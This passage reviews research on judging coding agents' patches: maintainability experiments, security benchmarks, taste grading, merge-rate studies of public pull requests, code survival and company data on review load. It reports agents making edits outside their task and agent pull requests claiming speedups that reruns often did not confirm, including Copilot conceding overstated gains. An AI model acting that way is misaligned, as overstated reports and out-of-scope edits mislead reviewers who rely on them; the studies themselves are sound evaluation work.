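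Cognition, which developed FrontierCode 2.0, has also found faults in merged human code. It reports that the reference solution differs from the merged pull request in 80% of the benchmark's tasks, often because people or automated checks found subtle cases that the merged version missed. In one task, an agent auditing the benchmark found a security vulnerability in the merged code. After a person confirmed the vulnerability, Cognition reported it to the project's maintainers.

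## Experiments on maintainability, security and project conventions

A maintainer who rejects a working patch because the code is poor is partly predicting that later changes will be harder or that something will go wrong in use. Researchers can check some of these predictions by running code. They can have an agent make a later change, or they can attack the finished program. They still need a person or a model to judge other qualities, such as whether a patch follows a project's conventions.

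### Building on agent-written code

The usual measures of maintainability count features of the source code. Cyclomatic complexity, for example, is the number of independent paths through a function. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, measured something closer to what a maintainer cares about: whether the next change succeeds. Their framework, CodeThread, comes from New York University and Carnegie Mellon University and turns an ordinary benchmark task into a chain of two pull requests:

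1. The researchers take the repository as it was before the human fix and delete the bodies of the functions involved, keeping their names and parameters.
2. A language model describes what the missing code should do, and an agent writes it again. The new version must pass all the pass-to-pass tests and fail all the fail-to-pass tests, so the old behavior is back and the original issue is still unsolved.
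3. The agent then tries to solve that issue twice, once starting from the agent-written version and once from the original human code. The benchmark's usual tests grade both attempts.

The follow-up issue, the agent and the tests stay the same, and only the authorship of the earlier code changes. Patel and colleagues drew on 1,377 tasks from 78 repositories in SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro and in FeatBench, a set of feature requests. Four models attempted them with the SWE-agent scaffold, once per condition. The fairest comparison uses the 406 tasks on which every model got through the second step. The published percentages work out to these counts:

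| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 | 191 | −6.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −9.6 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −6.2 points |

The average drop was about 5.5 points. The largest drop on any one benchmark was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, which supplied 259 of the 406 tasks. Results on the smaller sets mean little by themselves; on Multilingual, for example, each model's difference is a single task out of 32. The average drop was larger on refactoring tasks (8.2 points) than on bug fixes (4.1 points).

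An agent's results vary between runs, so some pairs of attempts would have different outcomes even if both attempts started from identical code, but each attempt should then succeed in about half of those pairs. In the full data, 454 pairs had different outcomes, and the attempt that started from human code succeeded in 64.3% of them.

Patel and colleagues then looked for features that predicted which attempt would succeed. The complexity and length of the earlier code did not predict this, so a team relying on those measures would have missed the difference. That is a reason to test maintainability directly. A change in how the agent's version checked its inputs or handled errors was a useful predictor, multiplying the odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed by 1.83. A language model identified these changes, and a human auditor agreed with its classification in 48 of 50 cases,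 but had seen the model's answer first. Even with all its predictors, the statistical model explained little of the variation.

In one Python task, the original function rejected a call with two lists, while the agent's version accepted it and built a result. The existing tests did not catch this. The agent later edited a different function to solve the follow-up issue, and a test for that issue failed because it required the call to be rejected.

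This example could also be an ordinary bug that the first set of tests missed. A second model-based analysis traced 54 of 262 such failures to a difference in the agent's earlier code and classified 195 as unrelated to that code, so most of the gap has no known cause. Some of it may come from the experiment's design. People wrote the follow-up tests for a codebase that contained the human version, and the models may have seen that version in training. Both would favor human code even if agent code were equally easy to extend. The filter in the second step also removed many tasks. On Verified, it left each model with 186 to 233 of the 441 eligible tasks.

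CodeThread doesn't test how people build on agent-written code. Patel and colleagues explain that this would require recruiting many developers, whose familiarity with each project would be hard to control. Confusing names and duplicated code may slow a person down more than an agent, but a person may also notice odd error handling that an agent would build on.

### Code that works and is unsafe

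*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a set of 186 features from open-source Python projects. Developers had once written each feature with a vulnerability that they later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked agents to write it from a description of what it should do. They then ran functional tests from before the fix and security tests that developers had added with it. People checked the security tests and loosened those tied to one implementation.

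Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent passed the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks, and both the functional and security tests on 11.8%. About four in five of its working patches therefore had the vulnerability that the security tests check for.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with newer models. Its benchmark, LSCBench, uses 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages, each at three scales from a few functions to a large part of a project. The six models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and security tests on 25.1%. The researchers work at the National University of Singapore and Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen model was used to help write the tasks. It was also one of the six models tested and ranked in the middle.

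One LSCBench task was to write the import feature of a Java application, which reads uploaded files in YAML, a text format for structured data. Kimi K3 read each file like this:

`new Yaml().load(text)`

The line works on ordinary files, and the patch passed all 14 functional tests. But with the library's default settings, an uploaded file can name Java classes for the program to create, which attackers commonly use to run their own code. The patch failed all four security tests. Kimi K3 had also written 33 checks, but they did not expose the problem. The patches from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read the files with the library's `SafeConstructor` option and passed both the functional and security tests.

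Models have improved since SusVibes appeared. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, runs an extended version of the benchmark and tells agents to follow good security practice. The first three rows below come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026), and the rest come from Haynes' *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (2026).

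| Model and agent | Functional | Functional and secure | Secure share of working patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

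Functional scores predict security scores poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 passed the functional tests equally often, but GPT-5.5 passed both the functional and security tests more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6.

Memorization also affects the ranking. Endor Labs discards a pass when its review concludes that the model reproduced the known fix. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 would lead Fable 5.1 by 46.4% to 41.3% if those passes counted. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports no such passes for Astra and gives Fable 5.1's security score as 36.9%, a difference of one task.

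An academic result suggests that the vendor Endor Labs has not exaggerated the gap between how often agents write working code and how often that code is also secure. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, working in OpenCode, passed the functional tests on 93.01% of the SusVibes tasks and both the functional and security tests on 28.49%. Endor Labs had measured 63.1% and 21.8% for the same model in Codex.

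These figures are not evidence that agents write less secure code than people do. Every SusVibes task comes from a feature that developers first implemented insecurely, so their original code would score 0% on security. The figures also don't measure how often an agent's fix for an ordinary issue contains a vulnerability, since many issues have nothing to do with security. Haynes compares merging an agent's patch whenever the tests pass to flipping a coin, but the comparison is fair only for work as security-sensitive as these tasks.

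Haynes makes a stronger point about cost. Of Fable 5.1's 156 working patches, 67 were secure, and a team without the hidden tests would have to examine all 156 to find them. At half an hour per patch and $100 an hour, the review would cost $7,800, compared with $672 to run the model. The half hour is an assumption, and Endor Labs has an interest in the conclusion, but even at five minutes per patch, the review would cost about twice as much as running the model.

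### Security rules that nobody stated

Some of the failures happen because the task does not mention security. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the LSCBench tasks asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of passing both sets rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and its functional score fell by only 1.5 points. Two other models gained 16 to 17 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained one. Security prompts helped less in the earlier SusVibes study, where Zhao and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to list the likely risks before it started. Its security score rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but its functional score fell from 57.0% to 50.0%.

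The reminder did little to prevent code that reveals data the program should withhold, or code that lets an outsider make a server send requests to addresses it should not contact. Without the reminder, the six models together wrote secure code for 34.3% of the memory-safety tasks but only 0.7% of the tasks about revealing data. Wu and colleagues suggest that careful programmers check array bounds without being told to, whereas what a response may reveal depends on a policy that the task never states.

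Sometimes the project's own code contains the missing rule. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), from the technology company Tencent and several Asian universities, presents CASE-Bench. This benchmark has 145 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, with notes on which existing code enforces the relevant rule. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to complete an image library's GIF reader. The library's readers for other formats reject images with a width of zero. When the prompt included none of that code, the model's version passed all the functional tests but divided by zero when given a zero-width GIF. When the prompt included the check from another reader, the model copied it, and its code was safe in every run.

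Agents that could search the repository themselves saw the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. About 71% of their searches were for functional terms, such as the name of a file format, and 9% were for security terms. Runs in which the agent saw and used the safeguard produced secure code 34.5% of the time, compared with 12.7% when the agent never saw it. Because the agents chose what to read, they may have found the safeguard more often on easier tasks, which could explain part of the difference.

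Models can fail to apply a rule correctly even when they have found it. OpenEMR, a medical records program, had a page that let any logged-in user amend a patient's record. The permission that the page should have required appeared only in the code of another page. When the models were given that code directly, they produced a secure version in 12 of 18 attempts. In four of the other six, they checked the permission only after the program had processed the request.

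CASE-Bench also measures how reliable automated security checks are. For each task, the researchers attack the running program with an exploit, and the results agreed with manual checks 95.7% of the time. Static analysis, which looks for dangerous patterns without running the code, is easier to apply to a new patch because it needs no exploit. But the two methods disagreed on 36.8% of 28,984 working solutions. Static analysis missed 40% of the solutions that the exploit broke and flagged 27% of those that withstood it, although some of the latter may have had other flaws. The exploit tests also missed some vulnerabilities. When the researchers wrote variants of the exploits for 40 tasks, these broke 7.3% of the solutions that had withstood the originals.

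### Conventions and taste

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) tries to grade how well a patch fits the project. Snorkel AI, which supplies data for AI development, gives agents short requests like those a colleague might send. Its website compares a 639-character request with the 6,008-character instructions for SWE-bench Pro's Open Library task.

When a request is short, tests are more likely to reject a correct patch, as happened with `get_annotation`, so Snorkel AI adds a validation agent that reads each submitted patch and writes behavioral tests to fit it. Experts design the recipes the agent follows, but the grade still depends partly on how well the agent writes tests.

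A patch counts as a "tasteful solve" only if it meets six conditions:

- it passes the fixed tests
- it passes the validation agent's tests
- it scores above 0.5 on a rubric
- its "bloat" is below a factor of two
- it scores above 2 out of 5 for following the project's practices
- it scores above 2 out of 5 for "relative taste"

In early July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 24.0%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 with 19.4% and GPT-5.5 with 16.0%. These scores count a patch as a failure whether it was broken or worked but missed a quality threshold, so they don't measure taste alone. Snorkel AI also chose the thresholds, and a real maintainer might accept a patch that narrowly misses one. The leaderboard percentages can't show how often that happens. METR's baseline showed that maintainers disagree with each other too often for perfect agreement to be a realistic goal.

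### Edits outside the task

Reviewers also object when a patch changes things it should have left alone. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (Eun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG in South Korea, tests whether a list of permissions would help. Before the coding agent starts, a second agent writes a "boundary contract" that lists which files the coding agent may edit, must edit, may only read and must not change. The contract does not describe the solution. The second agent works from prepared notes on which parts of the system usually change together.

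The pilot used 40 maintenance tasks in one company's system of more than 2,900 Java and XML files. A Codex-based agent attempted each task once with a contract and once without.

| Outcome over 40 tasks | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary edits | 56 | 22 |
| Expected edits left out | 62 | 34 |
| Blocking defects | 52 | 26 |
| Tasks with the required tests | 11 | 26 |
| Acceptable patches | 9 | 18 |

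The contract may have helped simply by pointing the agent to the right files. To check this, Eun and colleagues looked at the 21 tasks in which both attempts had edited at least one file in common. Unnecessary edits still fell, from 29 to 9, but acceptable patches rose only from 7 to 11. This is some evidence that the permissions themselves restrained the agent, although the two attempts may have read different code.

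The counts of edits are more reliable than the counts of acceptable patches. Anyone can check the edits by comparing a patch with a list of expected changes, though a good solution organized in another way would appear to contain unnecessary edits. Whether a patch counted as acceptable depended on a review that a model drafted and a person corrected. Nobody ran the project's test suite on the patches, and no second person reviewed them independently. Each condition was attempted only once, so chance could also account for part of the difference.

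### Which requirements a project can now test

Security has become the easiest of these requirements to test, but mainly for flaws that someone has already found. SusVibes can separate safe patches from unsafe ones because developers had discovered each vulnerability and written a test for it. A project can also write tests for its own past vulnerabilities and use general tools to look for common errors, such as writing past the end of an array. But someone must state a rule, such as who may amend a patient's record, before the project can test it. Recognizing that a new feature needs such a rule requires judgment, and the LSCBench results suggest that models are still poor at it.

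Maintainability can be tested in a more limited way. CodeThread takes its follow-up issues from a project's history, but a reviewer of a new pull request does not know what the next issue will be. Teams can therefore use the method to compare agents, but not to decide whether to merge a particular patch. It also provides little evidence so far about code that people will maintain.

File permissions are easy to enforce automatically. Eun and colleagues suggest that an agent's tools could refuse to edit protected files instead of relying on the agent to follow instructions. Someone still has to decide which files to protect, and some of the pilot's failures occurred because the contract was too narrow. Assessing readability, unwritten customs and taste still requires a judge. Senior SWE-Bench scores some of these qualities, which makes the judgments faster and more consistent, but a maintainer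 may still disagree with them.

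## Field records: pull requests and company data

Researchers chose the tasks in the experiments above, and no maintainers were waiting for most of the patches. Records of ordinary work don't have these limitations. GitHub's public history shows which pull requests projects merged and who later changed the code, and many companies log the same activity privately. But nobody gave agents and people comparable tasks, or chose at random which changes to review carefully.

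### Merge rates in public projects

The studies of public pull requests below all use AIDev, a dataset that Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan compiled from traces agents leave on GitHub, such as bot account names and credit lines in commits. Its 2026 release lists 932,791 agent pull requests in 116,211 repositories, all from January to August 2025. Much of the evidence therefore concerns agents that are now more than a year old.

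In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) report merge rates, the share of closed pull requests that a project accepted, for five agents. These rates average 77%, compared with 83% for people. They studied repositories with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. The figure for people covers pull requests without an agent label, so it may include some AI-written code.

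The average is a poor guide to any one agent's rate, and the same agent's rate can change a lot from one sample to another. The first column below shows the rates from Nakashima and colleagues. The second is calculated from counts in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026), which uses only repositories with at least 500 stars and excludes pull requests that only bots had reviewed. The third comes from *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers only changes meant to make software faster or less wasteful.

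| Author of the pull request | All tasks, 100+ stars | All tasks, 500+ stars, human-reviewed | Performance fixes, over 100 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 85.8% | 71.0% | 73% |
| Cursor | 74.6% | 71.4% | 42% |
| Claude Code | 71.3% | 61.0% | 73% |
| Devin | 55.5% | 53.6% | 30% |
| GitHub Copilot | 55.0% | 58.7% | 50% |
| People | 82.6% | not in sample | not in sample |

In the first column, Codex does better than people and accounts for two-thirds of the agents' pull requests. Its lead disappears in the second column, where the projects are more popular and a person has reviewed the work. Devin and Cursor do much worse on performance fixes than on tasks in general. Both the tasks and the repositories differ between columns, so the table can't show how much each affects the results.

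Qi and colleagues separated some of these influences for the performance fixes. Projects in the least popular third of their sample merged 64% of the fixes, and those in the most popular third merged 44%. But the pattern varied by agent. Codex's rate hardly changed, and Devin's rose from 19% to 35%. The kind of project mattered about as much as popularity, with merge rates of 69% for content software and 40% for build tools.

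The agents also differ in who opens the pull request. Copilot and Devin use bot accounts, so someone else has to merge their work. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the person running them, and that person also merged 81%, 95% and 84% of the accepted pull requests, respectively. They may have looked at the change before opening the pull request, and would be unlikely to open one for a change they disliked. A high merge rate for Codex may therefore partly reflect this earlier selection, which the public record doesn't show.

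Of the 306 self-merges in the sample, 209 took less than an hour, and 97% of those have no human comment. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio, merged a 19-line Codex fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was supposed to save a recording's frequencies so that zooming would not recalculate them. It checked whether the saved frequencies were still valid by comparing the recording with a stored copy, but it never stored one, so the program still recalculated them every time.

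Qi and colleagues found that a repository's history predicted acceptance better than the content of the fix. The merge rate rose from about a third for agents with the weakest record of merged work in the repository to 70% for those with the strongest. It also rose from 33% to 84% as the share of other agent pull requests the repository had previously merged increased. Fixes with tests were no more likely to be merged than fixes without them. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, and merged fixes had the larger share even when the agent and repository were the same. Maintainers may prefer changes that replace old code to changes that add a new mechanism beside it, although a correlation can't establish that.

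### Pull requests that close without an explanation

A rejection looks like a verdict on the patch, but often it isn't one. Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected agent pull requests and sorted them by the evidence left on the page:

- **Technical failures (35.7%):** a check or test failed, or a reviewer wrote that the change did not work.
- **Process reasons (31.2%):** for example, the request duplicated another, someone had found a different solution, or nobody had worked on it for a while.
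- **Unknown (33.1%):** the page held too little evidence to decide.

The true share of technical failures could be from 36%, if none of the unknown cases was one, to 69%, if all of them were. Leaving out the unknown cases gives 53%, but this assumes that maintainers close pull requests for the same reasons whether or not they explain why, which may not be true. Someone who tried out an agent for fun has nothing to explain when closing the result, and a maintainer may not think an obviously bad patch deserves a reply.

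Unexplained rejections were even more common in the sample of 654 that Nakashima and colleagues read, where 67.9% had no explanation. The figure was 69.0% for agents and 62.4% for people, so most of the missing explanations have nothing to do with AI. A bug or a broken interface was the stated reason for only 1.1% of the agents' rejections. This is far below Peralta's 35.7%, largely because Nakashima and colleagues looked for a reason in the discussion, while Peralta and colleagues also counted failed checks. A failed check shows a problem with the patch or the check, but not that someone closed the request because of it.

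Some closures involve no human decision. Devin closes its own pull requests after a week without activity, and inactivity accounts for 32.1% of its rejections in Nakashima's sample. In one case from *Merged, Not Measured*, Devin proposed a faster availability page for the scheduling program Cal.com. Nobody commented, and after almost nine days Devin posted a notice and closed the request. This counts as a rejection, though perhaps no maintainer read the patch.

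Merged pull requests can be just as hard to interpret. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests, and in 79.1% they saw neither a round of feedback and revision nor a commit by a reviewer. In 7.7% the agent revised its patch after feedback, in another 7.7% a reviewer added commits, and the rest were unclear. The people who stepped in mostly dealt with missing tests, the setup of automated checks or the project's conventions rather than the core of the change. METR's staff found something similar in the patches they reviewed.

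People stepped in on 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests and 1 of Codex's 167. These counts don't include revisions a developer made before opening the request, so they don't show that Codex's code needed less correction. They also don't include cases where a reviewer read a patch closely, found nothing wrong and merged it without comment.

### Performance fixes that nobody measured

Performance fixes are a good test of what a merge indicates about a fix's quality, because researchers can run the old and new versions and compare them. Ordinary tests are little help here, since a function that returns the right answer passes them whether it is slow or fast.

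Qi and colleagues searched 71,677 agent pull requests in a later snapshot of AIDev and identified 1,262 performance fixes in 582 repositories, using a text filter, then language models, then their own reading. Agents changed a test file in 37% of the fixes, but only 11% of the fixes came with a performance test or benchmark. That 11% includes benchmarks that can never fail because they print a time without setting a limit.

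One of the better examples also comes from Cal.com. Devin rewrote a function that took about six seconds to find free appointment slots when it had hundreds of date ranges to process, and reported that the new version took about 70 milliseconds. It added a test that failed if the function needed more than two seconds. Three minutes later, a maintainer suggested a stricter limit:

`expect(executionTimeInMs).toBeLessThan(1000)`

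A second maintainer approved the change, and the project merged it 1.1 hours after Devin opened it. The test's time limit is looser than the claimed 70 milliseconds, but the test would catch a return to six seconds. Nobody reported measuring the improvement again.

To see whether such claims hold, Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged fixes that had changed a test. They measured each at three workload sizes, with 12 runs per version. At the largest size, 18 fixes achieved the claimed speedup, 3 were faster but fell short of the claim, and 9 made no significant difference or slowed the program down. In 14 of the 30, the new version also behaved differently from the old one on inputs the tests did not cover. Some of those differences may be harmless, but a performance fix usually isn't supposed to change results.

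The researchers had to choose fixes they could build and measure without a database, network or user interface, so the 30 fixes are not a random sample. The sample still shows that a project can merge a fix, along with a changed test, and get no benefit from the fix.

Rejected fixes did badly too. Of 30 that reported a measurement, 23 ran. Of those, only 6 achieved at least half of the claimed improvement, 4 achieved less than half, and 13 achieved none. One change to the database engine Opteryx made a query on 1,000 rows 80 times slower. These figures are rougher, since the researchers ran each version only three times and an agent had to invent the workload for 16 of the 23. The researchers also used a different standard for merged fixes, so comparing the two success rates doesn't show how well maintainers choose which fixes to merge.

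Maintainers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the 480 rejected pull requests. In one of these, Copilot had changed a graphics modification for the game Skyrim so that it stored certain values instead of looking them up each time. A reviewer asked what this would save in practice, and Copilot replied that the gains were much smaller than it had first described. The pull request was closed four hours after it opened, although no test had failed.

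### How long merged code lasts

Another way to judge merged code is by how soon someone changes it. Some critics suspect that agents' code is "disposable", which would mean developers have to rewrite it sooner than code written by people. Earlier studies disagree on this. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, list one that found people's lines lasted longer than those of every agent it covered, another that found no significant difference, and a third that found some agents' code changed less than people's.

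Rahman and colleagues tested whether differences in method could explain the disagreement. They took 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories, about half of them by agents, and followed the lines until the end of 2025. They ran 88 versions of the analysis on the same code, varying nine choices of method, including how to track a line when a file moves, what counts as a change and whether to compare code only within the same repository.

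The main measure is the hazard ratio, which compares how likely an agent's line of code and a person's are to change at any given moment, if neither has changed so far. A ratio of 0.76 means the agent's line is 24% less likely to change, and a ratio above 1 means it is more likely to change.

Including generated files and code copied from other projects can greatly change estimates of how long code lasts, because projects tend to replace such files all at once. In this dataset, these files held 34.1% of the human lines but under 4% of the agents' lines. When the researchers left them out, 30.1% of human lines had changed by the end of the period. When they included them, the figure was 50.3%. The agents' figure was about 23% either way. Counting every line equally would make human code seem much shorter-lived than agents' code, mainly because more of it was in these files.

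The results also depend on how the researchers estimated statistical uncertainty. One commit can replace hundreds of lines, so those lines are closer to one observation than to hundreds. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed Devin's code changing sooner than people's. When they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, only 3 did, no more than after they shuffled the labels at random. When they compared code only within repositories, no analysis showed a difference.

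The result for the other agents, mostly Copilot, was more stable. Their code lasted longer than people's in more analyses than expected by chance, and analysis choices mostly changed the size of the difference, not its direction. With each pull request counted once and code compared within repositories, these agents had a hazard ratio of 0.76.

The reasons for later changes are just as easy to get wrong, because many studies classify commits by keywords in their messages. In the team's earlier work, a search for "auth", as in authentication, also matched "Co-authored-by", the credit line that agents add to their commits. This raised the apparent share of preventive maintenance among changes to agent code to 29.7%, compared with 18.8% for human code. Matching whole words removed most of the difference.

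Code survival, even measured perfectly, does not measure quality. A line may stay the same because it works, because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. Developers also change good code to add features. The lines in this study had all been merged, so reviewers had already had a chance to remove the worst ones. The study is evidence against the strong claim that merged agent code is disposable, but it doesn't show what would have happened without review. People made most of the later changes to agent code, whichever way the researchers counted.

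### More code and slower review inside companies

Company records cover work that doesn't appear in public projects. For *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton obtained data from Jellyfish, a firm that helps companies track their engineering teams. The data link GitHub activity with calendars, the dates on which firms adopted AI tools, and Jira, a program teams use to list tasks.

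Firms adopted agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at firms that had just adopted them with the change over the same period at firms that had not. This difference-in-differences design removes fixed differences between firms and trends that affect all of them. It assumes that the firms would have changed in parallel without the agents, which would be false if, for example, firms tended to buy agents just as they were starting large new projects. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long purchasing, legal and security checks took.

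The paper was revised on November 14, 2026. The revised figures below come from a summary by the software writer Chris Woodruff, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

| After a firm adopts agents | August 2026 version | November 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the data | 718 | 655 |
| Data run until | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
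| Resolved Jira issues | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |

Of these measures, resolved issues are the closest to finished work, because teams close an issue once the code is in use. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase in resolved issues of more than 12%, and the new estimate is slightly above that limit. The newer data include five more months, so better models or more practice may have raised output. Code still grew much faster than resolved issues, and on the revised figures each resolved issue now takes about 27% more code and 19% more pull requests than before.

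Much of the extra work went into review. The time from opening a pull request to approval rose by 56.1%. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, active review took 58.5% longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. If these figures are averages and the flow is steady, the number of pull requests awaiting approval at any moment has more than doubled, because the growth in pull requests (1.357 times) multiplied by the growth in time to approval (1.561 times) is about 2.1.

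Adding reviewers may not shorten the queue quickly, because it takes time to learn a codebase. According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviews and wrote most of the comments. Chen and Stratton estimate that labor spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labor spent on review rose by 43.4%.

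Their model projects that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its current speed, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. In the model, growth therefore depends heavily on review speed. Both forecasts are shaky because they extrapolate five years ahead from a few years of data on rapidly changing tools.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same pattern among individual developers. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's usage data for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had them.

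Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone) produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. They made 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but published only 1.3 times as many releases. The increase in code is far larger than the one Chen and Stratton found, partly because they measured whole firms, where many employees may hardly use the tools.

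To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of stages, each of which requires some human effort on the previous stage's output, such as reviewing code before merging it. How far more code can make up for less human effort depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which producers shift their mix away from human effort when it becomes 1% more expensive relative to AI output. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, while at very high values one can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

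A simplified version with one stage shows what this implies. Let *A* be the amount of AI-written code and *H* the human effort, both starting at 1 and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula for output is:

`output = (0.5 * A^-3 + 0.5 * H^-3)^(-1/3)`

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Increasing it tenfold raises output by 26%, and so would an unlimited amount, because the first term is already almost zero. Doubling both code and human effort would double output. The ceiling depends on the weight given to human effort. If that weight were 0.2 instead of 0.5, unlimited code would raise output by 71%. The researchers' full model has several stages and lets agents help with the later ones, but more code alone still brings a limited gain as long as people remain necessary at some stage.

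The elasticity is inferred from the shrinking gains, though, rather than from direct observation of people holding up the work. Part of the shrinkage may have other causes. Agents may write more lines for the same function, and a project that releases every three months may keep that schedule however much code it has. Human effort in the model also includes deciding what to build and preparing a release, so 0.25 does not measure the effect of code review alone. The estimate also describes the current process, which would change if people trusted an agent to review and merge its own work.

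There may also be too little demand for more software, which faster review would not change. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app stores, but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months.

### Whether the extra review is worth the time

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure covers more than review, because a person who tells an agent to try another approach has steered it, even if nobody reads the final patch closely. It therefore doesn't show how many changes would have gone wrong without a reviewer.

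Woodruff had argued that teams with too much AI-written code would start approving it without reading it. After seeing Chen and Stratton's revised figures, Woodruff withdrew the claim that most teams do this, and now takes the slower reviews as a sign that people are catching bad code. The strongest evidence is that bug reports per developer did not change significantly, although developers submitted more pull requests. If the number of developers stayed about the same, bug reports per pull request fell by roughly a quarter.

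Careful review could explain that fall. It could also have happened because the agents' additional changes were mostly small and harmless, or because many of them went into features that few customers had used yet. Jira reports also miss some failures, and the paper has no data on outages. In one of 21 interviews, however, an engineer mentioned outages from AI-generated commits, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all such code.

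Longer reviews are equally hard to interpret. A review may take an extra hour because the patch has a serious fault, because it is needlessly long, or because the reviewer and author disagree about style. Style disagreements probably explain some of the rejections in METR's blind study. Only the time spent on serious faults prevents failures, although shortening a patch may save time later.

A company could measure the benefit of human review directly by choosing low-risk changes at random, merging half after the tests pass and sending the other half to a reviewer. It would then count the failures, reversals and later repairs in each group. For riskier changes, it could have every patch reviewed and record the faults that reviewers found but the tests missed. Chen and Stratton's data show what companies spend on review, but without a comparison like this, nobody can tell how much of it they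 could save.

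## Surveys of reviewers and the dispute over removing human review

Company records show that reviews take longer once a firm adopts coding agents, but they don't show what reviewers do with the extra time. To find out, Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company (*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 2026). They don't name the company, but three of the four researchers work at Microsoft and the fourth was an intern there.

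### What reviewers report

The survey ran from July 29 to August 21, 2026. Newman and colleagues emailed 28,130 people who had recently commented on code, and 9% gave usable responses (6% finished the survey). Each person saw only some of the questions, so the results about the reviewer's role come from 322 people. Of these, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. In response to another question, 56% agreed that they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

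The interviews suggest two reasons for the shift. Some reviewers let AI tools clear up small errors first so they can think about design. Others have too much to read and no longer try to check everything. One interviewee complained that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review." Survey respondents also compared how often certain problems occurred before and after the arrival of AI-assisted coding.

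| Problem in review | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| There was too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| The description left out needed context | 20% | 47% |

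Descriptions have improved and testing seems no worse, but more reviewers encounter code with errors that are hard to see. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but also changed how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed the change only after merging the fix.

At the company, 82% of respondents had used AI to review code. Most thought it had improved the quality of their reviews (78%) and made them faster (68%). But people who used it more had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests, and those who had used it at all reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not. This suggests that adding an AI reviewer is not enough to clear the queue, though AI review may still save time, since the busiest reviewers may be the most likely to try it.

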